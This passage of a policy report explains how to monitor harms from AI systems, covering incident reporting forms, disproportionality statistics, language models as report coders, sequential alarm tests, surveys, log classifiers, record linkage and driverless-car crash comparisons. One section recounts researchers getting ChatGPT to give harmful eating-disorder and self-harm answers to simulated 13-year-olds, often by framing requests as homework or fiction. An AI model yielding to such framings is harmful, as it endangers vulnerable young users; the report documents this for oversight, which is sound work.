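| What are the patient's age group, sex and first language? (optional) | Some groups may suffer more errors than others |
| How can we contact you? (optional) | Staff store this separately and delete it after any follow-up |

Tests of *WeAudit* (2025), a tool that helps users check generative AI for harm, support this kind of structure. Of 45 users, 31 said the structured form helped them explain themselves and understand the harm. Several of the AI practitioners who read the reports particularly valued the answers on why an output was harmful and to whom.

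The process could run as follows:

1. **Publicise the form.** The hospitals put a link beside every note, both in the clinicians' software and on the patients' website. Reception staff can fill it in for people who don't use computers.
2. **Protect reporters.** Each hospital agrees not to discipline staff for an honest mistake that they report within ten days. The agreement excludes deliberate falsification and doesn't affect a patient's right to compensation.
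3. **Handle urgent cases.** A clinician reads each report within one working day and alerts the hospital if a patient may still be in danger, for example from a wrong dose.
4. **Remove names and sort.** Staff delete identifying details, merge reports of the same event and label each error from a fixed list, with an "other" category that someone reviews every week.
5. **Apply the condition.** If clinicians or patients at two or more hospitals report five medication errors of the same type within 30 days, the body warns all 40 hospitals and the provider within two days. It also checks a random sample of notes against recordings of the appointments, where patients have agreed to this. One death or serious injury is enough to start an investigation.
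6. **Reply.** Reporters get a receipt immediately and learn the outcome later. Every month the body publishes what it received and what it did, including its reasons for taking no action.

The threshold of five is a judgement, and under-reporting is a good reason to keep it low. If people report 6% of errors, five reports correspond to about 80 errors, and a threshold of 20 would mean waiting for more than 300 errors. A low threshold will cause some false alarms, but statistical tests can help reduce them once the body knows how many reports to expect in a normal month.

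The sorting in step four needs people who understand the work. In the *WeAudit* study, other users checked each report, and on average about 80% of them could see why the reporter found the output harmful. But in a few cases, most checkers failed to see a harm that every member of the research team understood. A patient's report that the scribe wrote "twice daily" instead of "every 12 hours" might seem trivial to a layperson, but the difference matters for a drug that has to stay at a steady level in the blood.

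If 40 hospitals used 40 different forms, filing reports would be tiring and the results would be hard to combine. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends consolidating AI reports for this reason. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for infrastructure that makes reporting less burdensome, because New York's RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. Many hospitals already have their own systems for reporting mistakes, so the simplest arrangement may be for them to forward the relevant reports automatically, as airlines do.

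## Finding patterns in the reports

The rule proposed for the AI scribe, five similar medication errors in 30 days, can work because it covers one product and one kind of harm. A monitor with thousands of reports on dozens of products has to search for signals, which are patterns that suggest a new or growing harm and call for investigation. Drug regulators search for signals with fairly simple statistics, but the results depend heavily on how staff prepare the reports.

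### Preparing the reports

A case definition is a written rule for deciding which reports count as a given harm. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) searched 20.7 million reports to the FDA for drugs linked to osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue, outside the jaw. Many reports said only "osteonecrosis", without naming a bone. Counting only reports with a more specific term gave 1,521 cases, while adding all the vague ones gave 33,964. The researchers settled on about 24,000, mainly by dropping vague reports that also mentioned a mouth, tooth or jaw problem.

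A chatbot monitor would face the same choice with a report that contains only the words "it talked to my son about suicide". It should write its definition before it sees the counts for each product, because staff who distrust a company might otherwise interpret vague reports unfavorably. The categories also shouldn't be too narrow. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) treats two terms as synonyms if a person reporting a single case might not know which to choose.

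Next, staff have to remove duplicates. Qi and colleagues deleted 4.1 million duplicate rows from 24.8 million. News-based databases can also contain duplicates. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the OECD's monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so it may count a story that returns to the news a week later as a second incident. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, warn that some duplicates will probably survive any cleaning, so someone should read the reports behind a signal.

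Staff should also record the product's version, or at least the date of the event, from which they can often work out the version. Otherwise, they may miss a problem that is concentrated in one version. Suppose 30 of a chatbot's 600 reports, or 5%, concern self-harm. If one short-lived version accounts for 100 of the reports and 20 of the self-harm cases, the share is 20% for that version and 2% for all the others.

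Finally, two people should code each report separately and a third should settle disagreements. Simple percentages make coders look better than they are when a harm is rare, because they agree on all the obviously irrelevant reports. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each label 10 of 100 reports as self-harm and agree on 94 of the 100, their observed agreement is 94%. Chance alone would produce 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

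### Language models as coders

A language model can read a million reports, which is too many for two people. Mengesha and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to decide whether entries in the AI Incident Database matched two of their monitoring questions, one on driverless-car injuries and one on chatbots. They compared its answers with those of three people on the car question and four on the chatbot question. The table gives the average kappa, a measure of agreement between two raters, for each kind of pair.

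| Decision | Cars: two people | Cars: model and person | Chatbots: two people | Chatbots: model and person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the incident match the whole question? | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Does it involve the right subject? | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Does it involve the right harm? | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

The model agreed with people on the overall decision slightly more than they agreed with each other. It did clearly worse on whether a driverless-car incident involved the right harm. The sample is too small to support much more than that. The researchers ran one model once, and one person agreed with it perfectly on the chatbots, possibly because that person had seen its labels. Without that pair, the model's average agreement falls from 0.81 to about 0.75.

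A kappa of 0.56 between trained readers means that they often disagree about what a report describes, which is a good reason to use two readers. A model and a person can also agree and both be wrong, since they can misread a vague report in the same way.

Much stronger models are now available, but a monitor should still test its own model on its own reports, including some that the model doesn't flag. If the model flags 300 of 10,000 reports as self-harm, staff could read all 300 and a random 500 of the other 9,700. If they found five missed cases among the 500, they could estimate that the model missed about 97 in all. The monitor should also recode old reports whenever it changes models, because a difference in how the models code reports could be mistaken for a trend. And it shouldn't rely solely on a company's own model to code complaints about that company.

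### Comparing shares of reports

Raw counts of reports depend on how many people use each product, which monitors often don't know. Disproportionality analysis doesn't require that number. Monitors use it to check whether one harm makes up a larger share of the reports on one product than of the reports on others. The table shows invented figures for a chatbot called A.

| | Self-harm reports | Other reports | Total |
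|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 30 (a) | 570 (b) | 600 |
| Other chatbots | 40 (c) | 3,960 (d) | 4,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio divides one share by the other:

a/(a + b) ÷ c/(c + d) = 5% ÷ 1% = 5

The reporting odds ratio compares self-harm reports with all other reports, instead of with the total:

a/b ÷ c/d = (30/570) ÷ (40/3,960) ≈ 5.2

The two measures are close when the harm is a small share of reports. Under-reporting doesn't change either measure if it is equal across kinds of harm. For example, if only 6% of A's users who suffer any kind of harm report it, the 30 and the 570 shrink in the same proportion. Both measures do change if A's users are unusually likely to report self-harm in particular.

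According to Cutroneo and colleagues, a common rule for the proportional reporting ratio requires a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports and a chi-square statistic (a measure of how far the table departs from chance) of at least 4. Chatbot A easily passes, with a chi-square of about 53. For the odds ratio, analysts usually want at least three or five reports and a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1. Chatbot A's interval runs from 3.2 to 8.4. If A had only 60 reports, three of them about self-harm, the odds ratio would be the same but the interval would run from 1.6 to 17.

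The European Medicines Agency advises that the choice of threshold matters more than the choice of ratio. If the threshold is too low, staff have to review many false signals, and if it is too high, they detect real ones late. Even a sensible threshold produces false signals when analysts make many comparisons. For example, 20 chatbots and 50 kinds of harm make 1,000 pairs. If none of the chatbots were unusual, about 25 pairs would still pass the confidence-interval test by chance, though requiring a minimum number of reports would then remove some of them.

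Passing the thresholds doesn't prove that A causes self-harm. People who are already suicidal may prefer A, just as people who take diabetes drugs already have a higher risk of pancreatitis because of their diabetes. A ratio of 5 also doesn't mean that A's users face five times the risk, or that A is more dangerous than a chatbot with a ratio of 3. Cutroneo and colleagues report that studies comparing these ratios with properly measured risks found only weak to moderate correlations. A high ratio is a good reason to read the 30 reports closely and look for other evidence.

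Comparing A only with similar products can reduce the bias that arises when products have different users, but it can also hide a harm that the products share. A new cancer drug that damages the heart may look normal beside other cancer drugs, because many of them do the same. If A is a companion app, a monitor should therefore compare it first with all chatbots and then with other companion apps.

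### Publicity, general harm and floods of reports

The next table changes the example in four ways. In each case the ratio gives the wrong impression of A.

| Change | Self-harm reports on A | Self-harm reports on others | Proportional reporting ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 600 | 40 of 4,000 | 5 |
| A news story prompts 30 more people to report self-harm involving A | 60 of 630 | 40 of 4,000 | 9.5 |
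| A causes many other harms too | 30 of 3,000 | 40 of 4,000 | 1 |
| A data leak prompts 1,400 privacy complaints about A | 30 of 2,000 | 40 of 4,000 | 1.5 |
| Lawyers collect 400 self-harm reports about chatbot B | 30 of 600 | 440 of 4,400 | 0.5 |

Publicity can prompt people to report a harm, which specialists call stimulated reporting. This may have happened with semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug sold as Ozempic and Wegovy. In July 2023 the European Medicines Agency began reviewing whether drugs of this type were linked to suicidal thoughts. *Semaglutide and Panic Attacks* (Melamed, Parsi‐Zahabi and colleagues, 2026) found that panic attacks rose from 6.7 per 10,000 reports on semaglutide in 2018–2022 to 42 in 2023–2024.

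The odds ratio against dulaglutide, a similar drug, was 5.1 for the whole period. Adjusting for age, sex and the reason for taking the drug reduced it to 2.8. Using only reports from before July 2023 reduced it further, to 1.4, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.75. That fits stimulated reporting, although the interval also includes a real excess. Randomised trials and comparisons with other drugs, which are better evidence, showed no consistent increase in panic or anxiety.

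Reports of suicidal thoughts followed a similar course. *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality* (2024) found a signal for semaglutide that persisted in comparisons with two other diabetes drugs. The FDA reviewed the wider evidence and in January 2026 asked for the suicide warning to be removed from the weight-loss products.

A monitor can look for stimulated reporting by calculating the ratio separately for events before and after a big news story. It shouldn't simply discard the later reports, because people with genuine cases also learn from the publicity that someone wants to hear about them.

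The third row of the table shows a more basic weakness, which is that no single harm stands out if A is bad in every way. The European Medicines Agency suggests also tracking each product's total number of reports. For example, if the scribe scheme normally receives one medication report a month, chance alone would produce five or more in about one month in 270. If it normally receives two, that would happen in about one month in 19. Growing use, publicity or duplicate reports can also raise the total, so this check needs usage figures.

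The last two rows show masking, in which a flood of reports hides another problem. The privacy complaints dilute A's own reports so much that the confidence interval for its odds ratio now includes 1. The lawyers' reports about chatbot B raise the share that A is compared with, so A looks safer than average even though its own reports haven't changed.

Qi and colleagues found a case of masking by lawyers' reports. Tenofovir disoproxil, an HIV drug, had an odds ratio of 158 for osteonecrosis outside the jaw, but lawyers had submitted 84.5% of the cases. Among reports from health professionals, the ratio was 6.3. The researchers also checked 34 drugs with no plausible link to osteonecrosis. Their ratios should have been around 1, but all were below 1, with a median of 0.16. Removing the drugs that dominated the osteonecrosis reports raised the other drugs' ratios about 2.35-fold.

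That is an extreme example. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* cites a general finding that serious masking is uncommon in large databases and mostly affects rarely reported events. But a new AI database would be small, and people are already suing chatbot companies over suicides. The database should record whether each report came from a user, a relative, a professional or a lawyer, so that analysts can recalculate the ratios with any one group left out.

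### Testing reports as they arrive

A product that is safe for most people can still be dangerous for some groups. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that looks for such groups in the reports on a single product. It compares a group's share of reports with its share of the people who could have reported. For example, if patients whose first language isn't English make up 10% of the appointments that use an AI scribe, the monitor might set a threshold of 2, so that the test raises an alarm when those patients account for more than 20% of reports.

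The monitor will want to check for patterns after every report, but an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if someone uses it once, at a planned time. Anyone who keeps repeating the test will eventually get a false alarm.

One version of the new test solves this with a method that resembles betting. A hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets that each new report will come from the group. The money grows by 80% if it does and shrinks by 20% if it doesn't. If the group's true share is 20%, the gambler breaks even on average, because 0.2 × 80% equals 0.8 × 20%. If the share is lower, the gambler tends to lose. In both cases, a result called Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching $10 to one in ten, however many reports arrive. Reaching $10 is therefore good evidence that the group's share is above 20%.

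If half the reports really came from the group, the money would grow by about 20% per report and reach $10 after about 13 reports. To test 29 groups with the same overall risk of a false alarm, the monitor would require $290 for each group, which would take about 31 reports, so testing many groups adds fairly few reports. In the real test, the size of each bet also adapts to earlier reports.

An alarm shows only that a group is over-represented in the reports. To conclude that the group suffers more harm, the monitor has to assume something about how readily its members report harm. Suppose the group makes at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as the average. If its share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of the population, its risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25, or 1.4 times the average. The monitor can't tell from the reports alone whether 1.25 is right, and publicity aimed at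 one group could make it wrong.

Dai and colleagues tried the test on reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, in the order VAERS received them. They allowed a 10% chance of at least one false alarm across 29 groups defined by age and sex. With a threshold of 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. A quicker test, whose guarantee is only approximate, flagged them after 34 reports, on 22 February. Studies later confirmed that young men were the worst-affected group.

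This result is encouraging, but the researchers already knew to look at myocarditis. Also, even without vaccination, young men get it more often than other people, so some of their excess would have appeared anyway.

Dai and colleagues' second trial used real mortgage decisions from three large American lenders in 2019, with simulated reports from rejected applicants. They counted a rejection as harmful if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and they checked 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. When the simulation made applicants with healthier finances more likely to report, the betting test with a threshold of 1.2 raised its first alarm after an average of 638 reports. The groups it flagged suffered the harm at 1.7 times the average rate. With a threshold of 1.8, the test needed about 16,000 reports, and in one of 100 runs it never raised an alarm. Dai and colleagues therefore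 advise starting with a low threshold and raising it, which doesn't invalidate the test.

They also simulated the reverse, in which struggling applicants were more likely to report. In one such setting, the quicker test raised an alarm after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged suffered the harm only 1.05 times as often as average. The betting test took 1,688 reports and found groups with 1.7 times the average rate. A monitor that plans to act on an alarm should usually accept the longer wait, unless the possible harm is severe.

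Both trials had fairly good figures for each group's share of the population, but an outside monitor of a chatbot may have to guess each group's share of users. If it assumes that teenagers are 10% of users when they are 25%, a threshold of 2 will eventually produce an alarm about teenagers even if they experience and report harm at the same rate as other users.

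## Measuring how often harm occurs

Reports can reveal that a product has a problem but not how often it occurs, since the number of reports also depends on how much the product is used and how many problems go unreported. To measure the rate of harm, a monitor has to choose which people or conversations to examine, so that it also counts those where nothing went wrong. It can test the system on a schedule, survey the public, sample a company's logs, or link records held by different organisations.

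### Scheduled tests

In a scheduled test, a monitor asks a system a fixed set of questions, scores the answers by written rules, and repeats this some months later. The results depend heavily on the questions and the rules.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested how well AI assistants answer questions about the news. According to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, the study covered 18 countries, 14 languages and four assistants: ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 broadcasters evaluated more than 3,000 answers in mid-2025. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* lists their criteria, which included accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the answer distinguished opinion from fact.

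The study found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, with serious sourcing problems in 31% and major errors of accuracy in 20%. Because the 45% includes answers that were true but badly attributed, the 20% is a better starting point for estimating how often assistants misinform people.

The 45% is also an average across products with very different rates. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing, according to The Sofia Globe's *Study*. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. Real users don't divide their questions evenly among four assistants, so 45% isn't the rate the public encountered.

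Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI products on questions about voting and candidates. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes more than 150,000 answers covering 63 close races. The researchers took their prompts word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which makes them more realistic than questions that experts invent.

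In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. Only 5.9% could have misled a voter into a mistake such as missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. The error rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). This is plausible. Researchers who tested five models before the 2024 election wrote in the Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn't have all the answers* that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as the chatbots. A test through the developer interface would also have missed Anthropic's safeguard that year, a pop-up in Claude that sent voters to a non-partisan website (Proof News,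 *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*). But Innovating for the Public Good says it got comparable results from the web version. A monitor can avoid this dispute by testing the product that people use.

A measured failure rate can depend more on the scoring rule than on the product tested. When the company Forum AI tested four chatbots on election questions, nearly 36% of answers contained a factual error and 90% failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection", according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

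### ChatGPT and simulated 13-year-olds

For its report *Safety Not Found*, the Center for Countering Digital Harm (formerly the Center for Countering Digital Hate) tested ChatGPT in October 2026 using accounts registered to fictional 13-year-olds. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the fullest account of the method. The researchers opened four free accounts, one each in the US, the UK, Ireland and Canada, and asked ChatGPT the same 30 questions from each, about eating disorders, drug abuse, and suicide and self-harm. They started a new conversation for each question.

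The researchers counted an answer as harmful if it gave instructions, encouragement or information that could enable the behaviour, or made the behaviour seem normal or attractive. An answer with enabling information counted as harmful even if it came with a warning or helpline number, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026). By these criteria, 49 of the 120 first answers (41%) were harmful.

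The researchers then spent up to 20 minutes trying to get a harmful answer to each of the other 71 questions, often by calling the request homework or fiction. They succeeded with 49, which brought the total to 98 of 120, or 82%. OpenAI paused the Irish account partway through, and the researchers counted the unfinished attempts on that account as safe.

They had also linked each account to a parent's account at least a day before the test. This addresses OpenAI's objection to an earlier test, which was that links can take hours to start working. The Irish parent received two alerts, the British parent one, and the American and Canadian parents none. All three alerts concerned suicide and self-harm.

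OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and argued that researchers don't apply this method consistently across AI products. That objection is a good reason not to conclude that ChatGPT is worse than its rivals, but it doesn't change how ChatGPT responded to these accounts.

The 120 answers are effectively a smaller sample, because they came from only 30 different questions and ChatGPT probably answered each one in a similar way on all four accounts. The margin of error on the 41% would be about nine percentage points if all 120 answers were independent, and about 18 points if the four answers to each question always agreed.

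### Why users meet a different rate

Neither 41% nor 82% is the share of teenagers' conversations that go wrong. To get from one to the other, a monitor also needs to know how common such questions are:

harmful answers = number of conversations like those in the test × failure rate in those conversations

Suppose 100 in every 100,000 teenage conversations resemble the first questions in the test. At a failure rate of 41%, 41 of the 100,000 would contain a harmful answer. If only ten resembled them, about four would. The test measures the failure rate, but only data from real conversations can show how common such questions are. Using the 82% figure would also require knowing how many teenagers keep trying for 20 minutes.

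Results from test accounts may also differ from those on real accounts. According to Brinsa, the Youth AI Safety Institute received parental alerts only on older accounts with weeks of sensitive history. The Center for Countering Digital Harm got its first alerts within 15 minutes on accounts with no such history. Until OpenAI explains the difference, nobody can estimate from either test how often real parents receive an alert.

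Interpreting a failure rate also requires a baseline. When NPR tested chatbots on foreign propaganda, the chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) that AI should be compared with existing search tools, which were never perfectly neutral either. If a search engine would have misled the same people more often, a chatbot that fails about a quarter of the time may still be an improvement.

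Scheduled tests are most useful for measuring change, provided the monitor keeps the method the same. The Center's *Fake friend* (2025) found that 53% of 1,200 answers were harmful, but most of that test ran through the developer interface and used different prompts, so the fall to 41% doesn't show that ChatGPT became safer. A monitor should reuse most of its questions each time, keep some of them secret so that companies can't train on them, and retest an older version of the system whenever the scoring changes.

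### Asking a sample of people

Surveys can measure harms that no test would provoke and that people never report. In the best-known example from a technology company, the 2021 "Bad Experiences and Encounters" survey, Instagram asked about 238,000 users whether they had had various bad experiences on the service in the previous seven days. About 13% of those aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances.

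The public learned of the survey largely through lawsuits and Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified to the US Senate in 2023. In October 2023, a group of US states compared the survey's results with Meta's published figures for the third quarter of 2021, which give the share of all views that went to content that broke Meta's rules.

| Harm | Users who said they had experienced it in the past week | Views of rule-breaking content |
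|---|---|---|
| Bullying | 28.3% saw it, 8.1% were targets | 0.05–0.06% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 6.7% saw it | At most about 0.05% |

The states argued that Meta's published figures made these harms look far rarer than the company knew them to be. Meta said, correctly, that the two kinds of figure measure different things, and the gap between them can be large. For example, if 0.055% of post views are views of bullying and a person views 600 posts a week, the chance of seeing at least one such post is 1 − (1 − 0.00055)^600, or about 28%. So both bullying figures could be right even if every user applied Meta's definition of bullying.

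The survey of users and Meta's count of views probably didn't measure the same thing. Users may call a post bullying when Meta's rules allow it, and much abuse happens in private messages, which a count of post views would miss. The survey is more useful to a parent because it gives the share of people affected, while the count is better for checking whether Meta enforces its own rules. Because Meta published only the count, it was easy to mistake one in 2,000 views for one in 2,000 users.

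A survey of chatbot users could copy Instagram's short recall period and its questions about specific events. But surveys measure rare harms poorly. If 0.15% of users suffer a harm, a sample of 10,000 will include about 15 people who were harmed, and chance could easily make it eight or 23. Mistaken answers make the estimate even less reliable. If 1% of the unharmed respondents misread the question and tick "yes", the survey will record about 115 cases, about 100 of them false.

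### Sampling logs with imperfect software

The few monitors able to get logs of real conversations can use them as a much larger sample. Nobody can read a million conversations, so the monitor needs a classifier, a program that flags the ones likely to contain the harm. Its accuracy is measured by sensitivity, the share of harmful conversations it flags, and specificity, the share of harmless ones it doesn't flag.

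Suppose 0.15% of conversations contain the harm, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%. A million conversations would give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Harmless | 4,993 | 993,507 | 998,500 |
| Total | 6,343 | 993,657 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 0.63% of conversations, more than four times the true rate, and only 21% of its flags are right. It wrongly flags just one in 200 harmless conversations, but there are so many of them that the mistakes outnumber the real cases.

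If the monitor knows the classifier's accuracy, it can correct the figure:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.00634 + 0.995 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.995 − 1), which correctly gives 0.15%. But the correction subtracts one small number from another, so a tiny error in the specificity changes the answer greatly. The next table keeps the flagged share at 0.634% and varies the monitor's assumptions about the classifier.

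| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.5% | 0.15% |
| 80% | 99.5% | 0.17% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 0.26% |
| 90% | 99.4% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 99.3% | Below zero |

An error of a tenth of a point in the specificity can make the harm look nearly four times rarer, whereas an error of ten points in the sensitivity hardly changes the corrected rate. To know the specificity to within 0.05 points, staff would have to read about 76,000 harmless conversations, and the corrected rate could still be anywhere from about 0.09% to 0.21%. The specificity can also change when users start talking about something new. If a popular television series deals with suicide, for example, false flags may rise, and the corrected rate will rise with them unless someone measures the specificity again.

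Checking the flags directly is usually better. If staff read a random 1,000 of the 6,343 flagged conversations and find 213 real cases, they can estimate that between 0.12% and 0.15% of all conversations are harmful and flagged. This estimate needs no assumption about specificity, but it leaves out the harmful conversations that the classifier missed. Those are much harder to find, since a random 10,000 unflagged conversations would contain only one or two. Staff are more likely to find them if they read more of the conversations that the classifier nearly flagged, as long as they adjust for the uneven sampling when they calculate the total.

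If a company reports the share of *users* with a flagged conversation, heavy users will also look more troubled than light users, even if they aren't, because each conversation is another chance for a false flag. At a specificity of 99.5%, someone who has 20 harmless conversations a week has almost a 10% chance of at least one false flag that week.

### Linking records

Conversation logs don't show what happens to people afterwards. To find out whether they went to hospital or lost a benefit, a monitor has to link records of who used a system with records of what happened to them. Drug regulators have similarly linked records of drug use with records of patients' health for years.

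In 2007 the US Congress told the FDA to build a system for actively monitoring medicines already on sale. The result, Sentinel, began as a pilot called Mini-Sentinel and became fully operational in 2016. It works without a central database of patients:

1. Insurers and health systems convert their records into a common format and keep them on their own computers.
2. When the FDA has a question about a drug, a coordinating centre writes a program and sends it to these partners.
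3. Each partner runs the program on its own records and returns the results, usually as totals without names.
4. The centre combines the results.

Because insurers record prescriptions and hospital stays for all their members, Sentinel has both parts of the harm rate, the number of people who took a drug and the number who were harmed. After the FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010, it received many more reports of serious bleeding for dabigatran than for warfarin, the older alternative. The agency then checked the bleeding rates in Mini-Sentinel. *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding* (Southworth, Reichman and Unger, 2013) reports that new users of warfarin had bled 1.8 to 2.6 times as often as new users of dabigatran. Doctors had probably reported bleeding from warfarin less because they already knew that the drug causes it.

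That comparison didn't fully adjust for differences between the patients. Graham and colleagues (2015) did so in a study of over 134,000 elderly Medicare patients. Dabigatran users had about a third as much bleeding in the skull as warfarin users, but 28% more major bleeding in the gut. So the reports had been wrong overall, and the first linked analysis had missed the higher risk of gut bleeding.

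An AI equivalent would need five things:

- a record of when each person was exposed to the system, and to which version
- a record of outcomes that someone keeps for everybody, whether or not they complain
- a lawful way to match the two
- a similar group of people who weren't exposed
- a common format, so that one query works everywhere

The AI scribe from the earlier examples comes close to meeting these conditions. Hospitals know which appointments used the scribe, and they also have records of prescriptions and readmissions. If they recorded the software version with each note, a coordinating centre could ask all 40 hospitals how many patients had a harmful medication error within 30 days of an appointment, with and without the scribe. The centre would have to check whether busier clinics had adopted the scribe first, since that could skew the comparison.

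Harm from general chatbots is much harder to measure. The company has records of who used the chatbot and health services have records of who was admitted to hospital, but no common identifier links them, and few people would want OpenAI to receive their medical records. A trusted third party could match the two sets of records for volunteers and return only totals. However, volunteers aren't typical of users, and fewer people remain unexposed for comparison now that over a billion people use chatbots. Comparing people before and after a change to the chatbot may be more practical than looking for people who have never used one.

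### Waymo and human drivers

Harm from driverless cars is better recorded than harm from chatbots, because companies have to report crashes and mileage is fairly easy to measure. But how the cars compare with human drivers depends on which crashes and drivers the analyst chooses.

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked for Waymo, studied 7.1 million miles that the company's cars drove without a human at the wheel. The cars had 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 2.8 for human drivers in the same areas. The human figure is adjusted for crashes missing from police records, commonly estimated at 32% of injury crashes. The table shows the results with other choices.

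| Comparison | Driverless, per million miles | Human, per million miles | Driverless rate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes, allowing for unreported human crashes | 0.6 | 2.8 | About 80% lower |
| Injury crashes, without that allowance | 0.6 | 1.9 | About 68% lower |
| Crashes reported to police | 2.1 | 4.7 | 55% lower |
| All crashes companies reported in 2025, against human crashes reported to police | 5.5 | 4.7 | About 18% higher |

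The last row uses the estimate by Mengesha and colleagues for driverless cars of all makes. It is a bad comparison because companies have to report minor scrapes that a human driver would rarely report to the police. This makes driverless cars look more dangerous than human drivers, although they look safer in the like-for-like figures.

Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a national average that includes them makes human drivers look safer than they are where Waymo operates. Counting crashes instead of crashed vehicles also makes human drivers look safer. If two human drivers each cover a million miles and hit each other, there is one crash in two million miles, but each driver has had one crash in a million. Waymo's rate counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so the human rate has to count both vehicles. Robotaxis also drive some miles with no passenger to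 injure, so a rate per passenger mile would make them look less safe than a rate per mile.

The measured benefit also depends on the choice of human drivers for comparison. An average over all drivers includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, compared liability insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims for human drivers. Injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for humans in the newest cars. The second figure is better evidence of Waymo's safety because the comparison is tougher. Neither comparison used sober professional taxi drivers, who would be the natural group for a city deciding whether to replace them.

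### When a test finds no harm

If a monitor finds no harm in n independent trials, the rate of harm may still be above zero, but the monitor can be 95% confident that it is below roughly 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3 ÷ n.

If a monitor finds no harmful answers in 3,000 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. This estimate assumes that the trials resemble real use and don't repeat one another. Asking 30 questions 100 times each gives 3,000 answers, but if the chatbot nearly always answers a given question in the same way, the monitor learns little more than it would from 30 trials. With no harmful answers in 30 trials, the rate could still be as high as about one in ten.

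*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research institute RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were at least as safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

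## Measuring effects on people's rights

A rights impact is an effect on a legally protected right, such as equal treatment, privacy, free expression or a fair procedure. A low rate is less reassuring for rights impacts than for many other harms. If a welfare office accuses one woman of fraud because of her nationality, it has probably broken the law, even if it treated 99,999 other claimants properly. The office can't defend itself by showing that the same software paid the others faster, whereas drug regulators accept that a useful medicine will harm a few patients.

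The woman may also never learn what happened. She knows that the office investigated her, but she can't see how it treated similar people of other nationalities.

A monitor should report rights violations and benefits side by side, never as a single net figure. Some people object that monitors have to add up rights impacts like any other harm, because no monitor can investigate everything and discrimination may show up only in the totals. Even the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights tell companies to deal with the most severe impacts first, judged partly by how many people they affect. The objection is right about where to look first, but it doesn't justify ignoring a confirmed violation because it is rare, or subtracting it from the benefits to other people.

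### Measures for four rights

| Right | What to measure | How the figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | How often the system selects people in each group, and how often it is wrong about them | Information on who belongs to which group may be missing |
| Fair procedure | How many people get notice and a specific reason, how many appeal and how many win | People who don't know about a decision can't appeal |
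| Privacy | Which data leave the service, who receives them and whether a name or email address goes too | Outside tests miss data that a company passes on from its own servers |
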